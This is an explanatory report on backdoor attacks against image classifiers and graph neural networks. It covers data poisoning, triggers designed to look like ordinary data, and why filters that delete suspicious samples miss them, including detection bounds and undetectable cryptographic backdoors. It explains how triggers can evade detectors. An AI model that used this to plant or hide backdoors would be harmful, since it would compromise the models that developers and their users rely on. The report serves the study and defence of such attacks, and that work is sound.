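# Backdoor triggers that look like ordinary data: why removal defences miss them in graph and image models

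## What a backdoor is and how removal defences work

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. When an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model assigns it a label chosen by the attacker, called the target class. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. Attackers can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the training data. Developers are exposed to this because they often train on more data than they can check. A common defence is to search the training data for examples that look unusual, delete them and train again. This can work well when the trigger stands out from ordinary data, but it is less reliable when the trigger blends in. The problem affects both image classifiers and graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items such as accounts or scientific papers.

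### An image example and a graph example

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor, using road signs. The researchers started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, added copies with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labelled the copies of stop signs "speed limit". The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

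The gap between 89.3% and 90.0% is too small for routine testing to reveal a backdoor. A developer normally checks a new model on images held back from training, and none of them carries the trigger. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoored models' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the model without a backdoor.

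Their attacker ran the whole training process. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed that an outsider who only supplies data can do much the same. It tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned images in the training set, the model put about 90% of triggered test images in the target class and still classified 92–93% of ordinary ones correctly, the same as a model trained on clean data.

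In a graph example, a model sorts the accounts in a payment network into honest and fraudulent. An attacker registers some fake accounts, links a few of them to each of several existing accounts, and gets those existing accounts labelled "honest" in the training data. The model learns to treat such neighbours as a sign of honesty. Later, a fraudster links similar fake accounts to a fraudulent account, and the model classifies it as honest. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, give fraud detection in transaction networks as an example. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, explain that the attack is plausible on social networks because many labels there come from user reports, which an attacker can falsify, and because linking fake accounts to a user is easier than changing links between other people's accounts.

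The fake accounts are called trigger nodes. The account they attach to is called the victim node, even when its owner profits from the attack, as in this case.

### How a graph neural network uses neighbours

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that link them. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describes it; for a scientific paper the list might record which words the paper contains. A graph neural network predicts a node's label from the node's own features and from those of the nodes around it, by a procedure known as message passing. In each layer of the network, every node collects the current numbers of its neighbours and combines them with its own. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, write the step for a widely used type, the graph convolutional network or GCN, as

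$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the numbers for all nodes at layer $l$. The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and adding the identity matrix $I$ includes each node in its own sum. The $\tilde{D}$ terms scale the sum by the number of links, so the result behaves like an average. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

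A plain average with one feature shows what an added neighbour does. Suppose that the feature runs from 0 to 1 among real accounts, and that the model calls an account honest when the average over the account and its neighbours exceeds 0.5. A fraudulent account has the value 0.2 and two neighbours with 0.1 and 0.3:

- With no trigger, the average is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2, and the model answers "fraudulent".
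- With one trigger node of value 2.6, it is (0.6 + 2.6) / 4 = 0.8, and the answer changes to "honest".
- With three trigger nodes of value 1.0 each, it is (0.6 + 3.0) / 6 = 0.6, and the answer is again "honest".

A check on the range of values would catch the node with 2.6 but not the three nodes with 1.0. A check on how often an account gains three neighbours at the very top of the range might catch those. A trigger changes the average less when the account has many neighbours. If the fraudulent account had 50 neighbours and the whole group averaged 0.2, the node with 2.6 would raise the average only to about 0.25. A second layer carries the trigger's influence one step further, to the fraudulent account's other neighbours.

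In this example the model's rule stays fixed, and the trigger would mislead even a model trained without poisoning. Poisoning changes the rule by training the model on victims with false labels, so the model gives the trigger more weight than its ordinary influence as a neighbour would justify.

Many real graphs show homophily, which means that connected nodes tend to have similar features or labels. In a citation graph, for example, papers mostly cite papers on related subjects. A defender can therefore look for trigger nodes that differ sharply from the victim nodes they are attached to. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) scores each node by the similarity between its features and the combined features of its neighbours. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. However, genuine nodes also vary a good deal, and Yang, Tang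 and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* that local variation in graphs leads detectors to flag harmless nodes.

### The benchmark graphs

Most of the graph experiments use the same four datasets. The table shows the accuracies Zhang and Dai measured without an attack, averaged over three types of graph neural network.

| Graph | Nodes stand for | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Accuracy without attack |
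|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Computer-science papers | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 83.9% |
| PubMed | Medical papers on diabetes | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 85.1% |
| Flickr | Photographs | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 46.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | Computer-science papers | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 65.9% |

In the three graphs of papers, an edge is a citation, while in Flickr it joins photographs that share something, such as a location or a gallery. Published sizes differ slightly. *Preference-driven Knowledge Distillation for Few-shot Node Classification* (2025) lists 10,556 edges for Cora, which is close to the total from counting each link in both directions. The figure of 1,433 features comes from *Graph Node-Feature Convolution for Representation Learning* (2018), but several attack papers give 1,443.

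None of the four graphs contains accounts or fraud, so the payment network above is an analogy. Results on citation graphs apply to it only to the extent that the two kinds of graph behave alike.

### What each side knows, and how to keep score

In the usual graph setting, the attacker can read the training data but does not know what type of model the defender will train. The attacker may attach triggers and false labels to a limited number of nodes before training, and may attach triggers to chosen victims afterwards. Zhang and Dai allowed the attacker to poison 10 nodes on Cora, 40 on PubMed, 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv, with at most three trigger nodes attached to each. The poisoned nodes make up less than 0.4% of the nodes in each dataset. False labels are a larger share of the training labels, because only about a tenth of the nodes in these experiments have labels for training.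 On Cora, for example, there were 10 false labels and 200-odd true ones.

The defender trains a model on the poisoned graph without knowing which nodes are victims, which are trigger nodes or which class is the target. The trained model must then classify nodes in a new graph that may contain more triggers. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both assume this kind of defender. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) instead considers a defender who receives a trained model from an untrusted supplier and has only part of the data. Deleting training examples is of little use in that case, so the defender has to repair the model. *IU* (2026), a paper on image backdoors, calls such repairs, for example pruning neurons, "removal-based". In this report, the term means a defence that deletes data.

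Two numbers measure the outcome:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered test inputs that the model puts in the target class.
- **Clean accuracy** is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly.

A defence needs both a low attack success rate (ASR) and high clean accuracy. A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero but misclassifies every genuine member of that class. Clean accuracy also means little without the dataset's baseline, since 46% is normal on Flickr but would be a large drop on Cora.

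Yang and colleagues exclude victims that already belong to the target class when they calculate attack success rate (ASR), but the formula in a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes them. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect model without a backdoor would have an ASR of 10% under the survey's formula, because it labels target-class images correctly. Comparing low ASR figures from different papers therefore requires checking whether each paper includes these victims.

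For the graph benchmarks, researchers commonly hold back 20% of the nodes. They attach triggers to half of these to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and use the other half to measure clean accuracy.

### The removal pipeline

Removal-based defences share a sequence of steps, which the method of Tran and colleagues for images illustrates:

1. **Score every sample.** The defender trains a model on all the data and records its internal representation of each image, a long list of numbers. Within each class, the defender finds the direction along which these representations vary most. An image's score is its squared distance from the class average along that direction.
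2. **Choose a cutoff.** Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and mark 1.5 times that number as suspicious, starting from the highest score.
3. **Delete** the marked images.
4. **Retrain** a new model from scratch on the rest.

The defender does not know the target class, so they delete images from every class. If they assume at most 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, they delete 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are harmless, even if the method finds every poisoned image.

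Filters for graphs delete nodes or edges. Zhang and Dai score nodes with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds rare patterns less accurately than common ones, so a large error marks a node as unusual, and the filter removes the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. In Cora's training graph, that is about 66 nodes, while the attack adds at most 30. Dai and colleagues instead cut the 10% of edges that join the least similar nodes. On an unpoisoned OGB-arxiv graph, this lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2%.

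If trigger nodes have the highest scores, a small cut removes them all. A trigger that resembles ordinary data is a way to disrupt this ranking. If the trigger nodes' scores are spread in the same way as those of clean nodes, a 3% cut removes only about 3% of the triggers, and a defender would have to delete most of the graph to remove most of them.

A filter can run at training time, test time or both. At training time, it removes poisoned examples before the final model learns from them. At test time, it inspects each new input and can strip the trigger nodes from a victim before the model predicts. Zhang and Dai run their filter at both times, with the scoring model and cutoff fixed for the test. Yang and colleagues run the same kind of filter only in training, but note that it could also run at test time. This choice affects what ASR measures. A test-time filter can bring ASR to zero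 even though the model still contains a working backdoor. If the filter runs only in training, every test trigger reaches the model, so ASR measures what the model itself has learned.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Papers on backdoors describe triggers as stealthy, unnoticeable or imperceptible, and the words cover three separate properties.

A trigger may be invisible to a person. Abbasi and colleagues describe image triggers that warp a picture too slightly for the eye to notice. Invisibility matters less in graphs, because people are poor at inspecting them anyway. Yang and colleagues point out that a person can seldom tell a node's true label by looking at its features and links.

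A trigger may look ordinary to a statistical detector. Zhang and Dai call a trigger in-distribution if its anomaly score under a given outlier detector stays below a given threshold, so whether a trigger is in-distribution depends on the detector. The three accounts with value 1.0 in the example above are in-distribution for a range check, but perhaps not for any other detector.

Finally, the poisoned samples may be correctly labelled. In such a clean-label attack, comparing each sample with its label reveals no mistake. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies a clean-label attacker who can add nodes but cannot change labels, existing nodes or existing edges.

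An attack can have one of these properties and lack the others. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues used a single grey pixel as the trigger. On a photograph of an aeroplane, a viewer could take it for a bit of cloud. But the poisoned photograph was labelled "bird", an error obvious to anyone who looked, and the pixel left a clear mark in the model's internal representation.

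## What theory says about telling a trigger from ordinary data

A detector can exploit only the differences that exist between clean and triggered data. Statisticians measure the size of such a difference with the total variation distance, $d$. Take any yes-or-no test, such as whether a node has a feature value above 0.9, and compare the share of clean samples that pass it with the share of triggered samples that pass it. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any test can produce. If a sample $x$ has probability $p(x)$ among clean data and $q(x)$ among triggered data, then

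$$d = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Here $A$ is the set of samples that pass the test, and $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the probabilities that a clean sample and a triggered sample, respectively, fall in $A$. If $d=0$, clean and triggered data follow the same distribution and no test can tell them apart, while $d=1$ means the distributions don't overlap, so some test separates them perfectly.

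### Limits on the best possible detector

Most detectors give each sample a score without fixing a cutoff for flagging it. Researchers rate them by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of triggered samples caught against the share of clean samples wrongly flagged. The AUC equals the chance that a random triggered sample scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

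*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves an upper limit on the AUC of any detector. The paper concerns machine-written text, but its theorem holds for any two distributions, here clean and triggered samples. At any cutoff, the share of triggered samples a detector catches can exceed the share of clean samples it flags by at most $d$, the total variation distance between the two distributions. Applying this limit at every cutoff gives a maximum AUC of $1/2 + d - d^2/2$.

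The best detector also has a guaranteed minimum. A defender who knew the best yes-or-no test could use its answer as the score, and this alone gives an AUC of $(1+d)/2$. The same minimum follows from an exact formula for the best AUC by Chen, Esfandiari and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization*. Together,

$$\frac{1+d}{2} \;\le\; \text{AUC}_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}+d-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

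For $d = 0.1$, the best AUC lies between 0.55 and 0.595. It is 0.55 if 50% of clean nodes and 60% of trigger nodes have a certain feature and the two groups are otherwise alike. It is 0.595 if 10% of each group have values never found in the other group and the rest of both groups follow the same distribution. In either case, a cutoff that flags 3% of clean nodes catches at most 13% of trigger nodes. An AUC of 0.9 requires a $d$ of at least 0.55.

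The best detector ranks samples by the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which requires knowing both distributions. A real defender knows neither, so a real detector can do much worse than $(1+d)/2$, and a low AUC from one detector is weak evidence that $d$ is small. Estimating $d$ directly from a finite sample of complex data is also extremely hard.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Yet Effective*, use a related bound to justify DPSBA, an attack on models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. DPSBA trains its triggers to evade two anomaly detectors. An appendix to the paper gives $(1+d)/2$ as the minimum AUC for every score function. This cannot be right, because a detector that gives all graphs the same score has an AUC of 0.5 even when $d=1$. In the proof, they take $(1+d)/2$ as the AUC of the optimal detector and infer that no detector can score lower, but the optimal AUC is a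 maximum. They then conclude that the AUC approaches 0.5 as $d$ approaches zero. That is true of the best detector, but it follows from the upper limit on AUC, not from the claimed minimum. The argument also needs evidence that DPSBA makes $d$ small, and evading two particular detectors does not show that.

In another theorem in the appendix, Wang and colleagues derive that $d$ is at least a constant times $M/N$, where $M$ is the number of trigger nodes and $N$ is the total number of nodes in the graph. The derivation turns a shift in average features into a bound on $d$, a step that requires a limit on how large the features can be. They also argue that attacks on whole graphs shift the data more than attacks on single nodes do, but they call their estimate for single nodes "heuristic".

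### What the distance leaves out

The value of $d$ depends on what data a detector examines. For complete test inputs, a working backdoor makes $d$ large, because the backdoored model's own prediction can be used as a test for triggered inputs. If the model puts 95% of triggered inputs and 5% of clean inputs in the target class, then $d$ is at least 0.90. This test gives the defender little help, since it also selects the genuine members of the target class. But $d$ can be small between triggered inputs and those genuine members, or when a filter examines only the features of single nodes and ignores what they are attached to.

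The AUC bound covers samples judged one at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between the two distributions grows when a detector judges many independent samples from the same source together. With $d=0.1$ for single nodes, a detector that knew both distributions could almost always tell a batch of 1,695 trigger nodes from a batch of 1,695 clean ones. A poisoned dataset is not already sorted into trigger and clean batches, however, and nodes in a graph are not independent. Still, a pattern that looks ordinary in one image may be easy to notice when it repeats across 250 images with the same label.

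### Why rare triggers survive a filter

Zhang and Dai's attack budget on OGB-arxiv shows what small differences mean in practice. With 565 victims and three trigger nodes each, the attacker adds 1,695 trigger nodes to a training graph of about 135,500. They make up 1.2% of the resulting 137,000 or so nodes. A filter that deletes the top-scoring 3% removes about 4,115 nodes, and the outcome depends on where the trigger nodes rank:

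| How trigger nodes score | Trigger nodes deleted | Clean nodes deleted | Trigger nodes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above all clean nodes | 1,695 | 2,420 | 0 |
| As far above clean nodes as $d=0.1$ allows | 218 | 3,897 | 1,477 |
| Like clean nodes | 51 | 4,064 | 1,644 |

In the last case, if the filter removes each trigger node independently, about 516 of the 565 victims keep all three. These figures are calculated, not measured, and real triggers may fall anywhere between the rows.

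Because trigger nodes are rare, most of the nodes flagged by even a good detector can be clean. A detector that catches 90% of the trigger nodes and wrongly flags 5% of clean nodes would flag about 1,526 trigger nodes and 6,774 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged node in five is a trigger. That is a serious problem for a bank that wants to investigate each flagged account. A defender who deletes the flagged nodes loses 5% of the clean data, but it matters more whether the 170 trigger nodes left behind are enough to teach the model the backdoor, which we cannot tell from the distance $d$.

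### When a trigger is just another feature

The argument so far assumes that clean data follow a definite distribution and that triggered data depart from it. Classical methods for finding corrupted data rely on knowing something about that distribution, for example that it resembles a bell curve. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody has such a description for photographs. They argue that without one, a backdoor trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature.

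Their main example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Models trained on the altered data were more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it contained a hat. Each altered photograph is fairly plausible, and a model could have learned the same rule without an attacker, from a collection whose cats happened to wear hats. Some triggers need no poisoning, since a tennis ball already has a similar effect in the unaltered ImageNet data.

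This argument rests on examples, not a theorem, and it concludes only that the data alone cannot reveal whether someone put the hats there on purpose. An algorithm could well discover that hats push predictions towards "cat". A defender with outside information, such as a trusted older copy of the dataset or a record of who supplied each image, has more evidence about whether the hats were planted.

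Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, stated or not, that an attacker can try to break. Some methods, such as the one by Tran and colleagues, assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in the model's internal representation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, but a trigger such as a hat need not be small or have that shape. Others assume that learning from poisoned samples does not help the model on clean ones, which may be false when the poisoned samples are correctly labelled. Certified defences guarantee safety against a limited number of poisoned samples, but they need the model to classify well using only features that occur in many examples, and many useful features in real datasets are rare.

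### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker cannot break so cheaply: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by asking how much one more example helps. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ other such examples. The output here is the margin, which is larger when the model favours an example's given label more clearly. The strength of the feature is

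$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed to the training data has a large effect on how well a model recognises that breed, whereas adding one more picture containing grass changes little. A backdoor should be strong in the same sense as the rare breed. A model trained without poisoned examples does not respond to the trigger and a model trained on all of them does, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere between these two cases. If another feature with equally many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

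To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they use datamodels. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts how a network will treat one particular image from the list of images in its training set. The method works as follows:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the dataset. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models per experiment.
2. For each image $z$, fit a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every training image $i$. The weight estimates how much the presence of image $i$ raises the model's output on $z$.
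3. Look for a group of images that strongly support one another. For a group $T$ of $p$ images out of $n$, the estimated strength is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in T}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in T}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin T}w_{z,i}\right)$$

4. Delete the images that turn up most often in such groups, and retrain.

By the accompanying theorem, the group with the highest value is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples, by a margin that exceeds the datamodels' possible error. The required margin grows with both $p$ and $n$. For 750 poisoned images among 50,000, it is about 22,000 times the product of an unspecified constant and the square root of the datamodels' average squared error. Finding the highest-value group is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers use a local search that swaps images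 in and out. The theorem's guarantee does not cover the result of that search.

The method was tested on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives the models' accuracy on triggered images, measured against the true labels, so low accuracy means the attack works. Accuracy on clean images was 86–87% before the defence.

| Poisoned labels | Share poisoned | Accuracy on triggered images, no defence | AUC of the search's scores | Accuracy on triggered images after deletion |
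|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9% | 0.94 | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 12.9% | 0.92 | 83.1% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 49.6% | 0.74 | 84.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 10.7% | 0.80 | 83.7% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 75.6% | 0.93 | 83.7% |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9% | 0.93 | 84.8% |
| Correct, simpler variant | 5% | 71.7% | 0.91 | 84.0% |
| Correct, simpler variant | 10% | 52.1% | 0.96 | 84.7% |

The method worked even against weak attacks. The weakest lowered accuracy by only about 11 percentage points, and the search still ranked its poisoned images well. The ranking was worst, at 0.74, for a wrong-label attack of medium strength, but deletion restored accuracy in that case too.

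The assumption failed for the strong attack in the table's second row. With 2,500 poisoned images in the dataset, a random half contained so many that adding one more made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero, and it separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99. A working backdoor guarantees that $g$ rises steeply somewhere, but the method works only if the rise occurs at the number of poisoned images in its subsets. The researchers found the problem by examining images they knew to be poisoned, which a defender cannot do.

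All eight attacks used standard planted triggers, so the table does not show how the method would handle the hats. An attacker who accepted a lower success rate could also choose a trigger weaker than some natural feature, and the algorithm might then delete the natural examples. Clean accuracy also fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points when Khaddaj and colleagues removed 10% of the training images, or 20% in the saturated experiment. Training 100,000 models is possible with small networks on CIFAR-10 but hardly practical for a large deployed model.

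### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) uses memorisation capacity to explain why a model can learn a rare extra rule without getting worse at its main task. Memorisation capacity is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a type of model can give arbitrary labels while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly.

If a linear classifier has two features and the second is zero in all clean data, training on that data determines how the classifier uses the first feature but does not constrain the weight on the second. An attacker can set that weight by adding mislabelled examples with a non-zero second feature, without changing any prediction on clean data. Manoj and Blum prove that when a model has far more dimensions than the data occupy, even a random direction usually works as a trigger. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples,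 but these can be a vanishingly small share of a large training set.

Their general theorem is that a backdoor attack exists whenever the capacity for suitable triggers is above zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates it with the converse: at zero capacity, no attack can meet the theorem's conditions for success. The theorem assumes an idealised setting with two classes, where some model of the chosen type labels everything correctly and the learner picks any model with the fewest training errors. A learner with more knowledge can do better. In one of their linear examples, the learner knows a safe margin and tries to find a classifier that separates the classes by that margin. This fails on sufficiently poisoned data, which warns the defender.

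The theorem has little bearing on in-distribution triggers because it requires the sets that the model memorises to have probability zero in clean data. This makes $d$ equal to 1, and a detector given the clean distribution would catch every triggered input. A trigger that also occurs in clean data conflicts with correctly labelled examples. Suppose that 0.1% of clean inputs contain the pattern and belong to classes other than the attacker's target. A model that always predicts the target class when the pattern is present will misclassify these inputs, which lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Routine testing would not detect so small a loss, so the conflict does little to protect a deployed model.

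Manoj and Blum also prove, under further assumptions, that filtering out poisoned examples and learning a backdoor-free model are nearly equivalent, so an algorithm for one yields an algorithm for the other. Where this equivalence holds, robust training cannot succeed if filtering is impossible. However, the proof uses the same idealised framework and does not rule out robust training against triggers that overlap with clean data.

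### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A small $d$ is enough to defeat detection, but detection can also fail when $d$ is large. Two distributions can differ greatly and still be impossible to tell apart in any reasonable computing time, which is what keeps encrypted messages secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to build provably undetectable backdoors.

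Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a client. In their example, a bank outsources a model that approves loans, and the dishonest supplier keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change any application slightly so that the model approves it. The paper gives two main constructions:

- **For a client who can only query the model**, the supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce. Any type of model can carry such a check. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is infeasible, provided that one-way functions exist, a basic assumption of cryptography.
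- **For a client who can inspect everything**, including the weights and the training data, the supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network and leaves the first layer random. Telling the altered numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems, on which much of post-quantum cryptography rests.

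The training data in the second construction are entirely clean, so a removal-based defence has nothing to delete. The result therefore does not show that poisoned data can hide equally well. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably fail their standard, because spectral defences such as Tran and colleagues' have succeeded. The second construction also does not cover ordinary deep networks, whose training adjusts all layers. The paper leaves open whether this backdoor could survive further training. A client can prevent this backdoor by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the supplier used them.

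*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this idea with constructions that no algorithm can detect, whatever its computing power. In the terms used above, $d$ itself is then negligible, but here it measures the distance between honest and backdoored models instead of between clean and triggered data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether, in practice, an attacker needs special cryptographic tools or only ordinary numerical software.

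Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such protection is impossible for backdoors planted through poisoned labels. The attacker has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and passes it to the model only through labelled examples. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails because the model can't learn it either.

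Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers made of number sequences. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both, no better than guessing. In that case, the attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

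The proof requires a defender who can inspect the model and already has examples labelled as triggered or not. Defenders lack such labels when triggers look ordinary. Kaneko treats obtaining the examples as a separate problem, and a further experiment suggests that this can be hard. The defender searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, each made up of several text strings that had to appear together. This worked for up to eight strings, though it often needed more samples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 samples.

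### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, defend against backdoors without first checking for them. They treat the model as a source of mostly correct answers that may be wrong on inputs the attacker chooses, and they avoid querying it directly on those inputs.

They illustrate the principle with a faulty program that adds numbers modulo $n$, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The program gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct more than half the time, so repeating the procedure and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even though the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

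For machine learning, the paper proves that similar methods work when the true labels follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the true label is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe prediction for a suspicious input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to $x^*$. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so the backdoor rarely affects the model's output there. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad prediction. The number of queries does not depend on the number of features, and the defender needs no training data.

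With $n$ features, this method needs a model whose error is at most $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs to keep the final error at or below $\delta$. For 1,000 features and a final error of 0.1, the model's error can be at most 0.000005. An improved version tolerates larger model errors but assumes the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another method cleans a whole model at once by recovering its most important components and re-estimating them from fresh, correctly labelled samples. It applies when the features are yes-or-no values drawn uniformly at random and the labels follow, for example, a shallow decision tree.

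These guarantees hold however the attacker built the backdoor, including by poisoning. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of trusted samples, but generally has to assume that the true labels follow the required pattern and that the inputs have a known distribution. Photographs and citation graphs do not obviously meet either condition. Graphs add a further difficulty because a node's label depends on its neighbours. A defender would need a way to replace one suspicious neighbourhood with several random ones whose labels together determine the answer.

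## Experiments on image classifiers

Many filters for image data rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean images form distinct groups inside a trained network. Experiments up to 2021 mostly supported this assumption, and detectors built on it often removed nearly every poisoned image. Later experiments produced triggers that violate it, and some researchers turned to defences that change how the network is trained.

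### Activation clustering

Activation clustering examines a network's activations, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each image. If latent separability holds, these activations form two groups in the target class and one group in every other class.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain why this should happen. A network recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs. It puts a stop sign with a sticker in the same class for a different reason, namely the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Different reasons should leave different activations. Their filter works in four steps:

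1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the activations of every training image.
2. Sort the images by class and reduce each list of activations to ten numbers.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves the centres to the middle of their points and repeats.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

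The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters for any class, poisoned or not. Chen and colleagues tried three checks. The first was cluster size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. The second was the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to the other cluster with its distance to the rest of its own. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that overlap. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlapped slightly. The third and most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the images left out. The new model gave most clean images their original label but assigned most poisoned ones to their true class.

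In the first experiments, with 10% of a collection of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. It sorted 100% correctly on traffic signs and film reviews. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class did not worsen the results, so natural subgroups within a class did not disrupt the method. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", though they called for further work.

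These tests used conspicuous triggers, and poisoned images made up roughly 10% to 33% of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 photographs. The silhouette check also fails for some triggers that no attacker planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched ordinary models for patterns that act as triggers and found that many sets of only clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets containing those patterns.

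### Spectral signatures

The spectral method of Tran and colleagues relies on the same assumption but ranks images instead of clustering them. If $r_i$ is the network's representation of image $i$, $\bar r$ is the class average and $v$ is the top singular direction, a vector of length 1 along which the class varies most, the score is

$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose a class holds ten images and the network describes each with two numbers. Eight images are clean, two at each of (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Two are poisoned and lie at (0, 6) and (2, 6). The class average is (1, 2). The images vary most along the second number, so $v = (0, 1)$, and the score is the squared difference between an image's second number and 2. Clean images score 0 or 4, and poisoned images score 16. A defender who expects at most two poisoned images deletes the three images with the highest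 scores, which include both poisoned ones.

If the poisoned images are instead at (0, 2) and (2, 2), where clean images already lie, the average becomes (1, 1.2), and the class varies slightly more along the first number than along the second. The direction $v$ therefore switches to (1, 0), and all ten images score exactly 1. The scores no longer distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, so the defence can only delete three images at random, which gives it a 30% chance of removing any given poisoned image.

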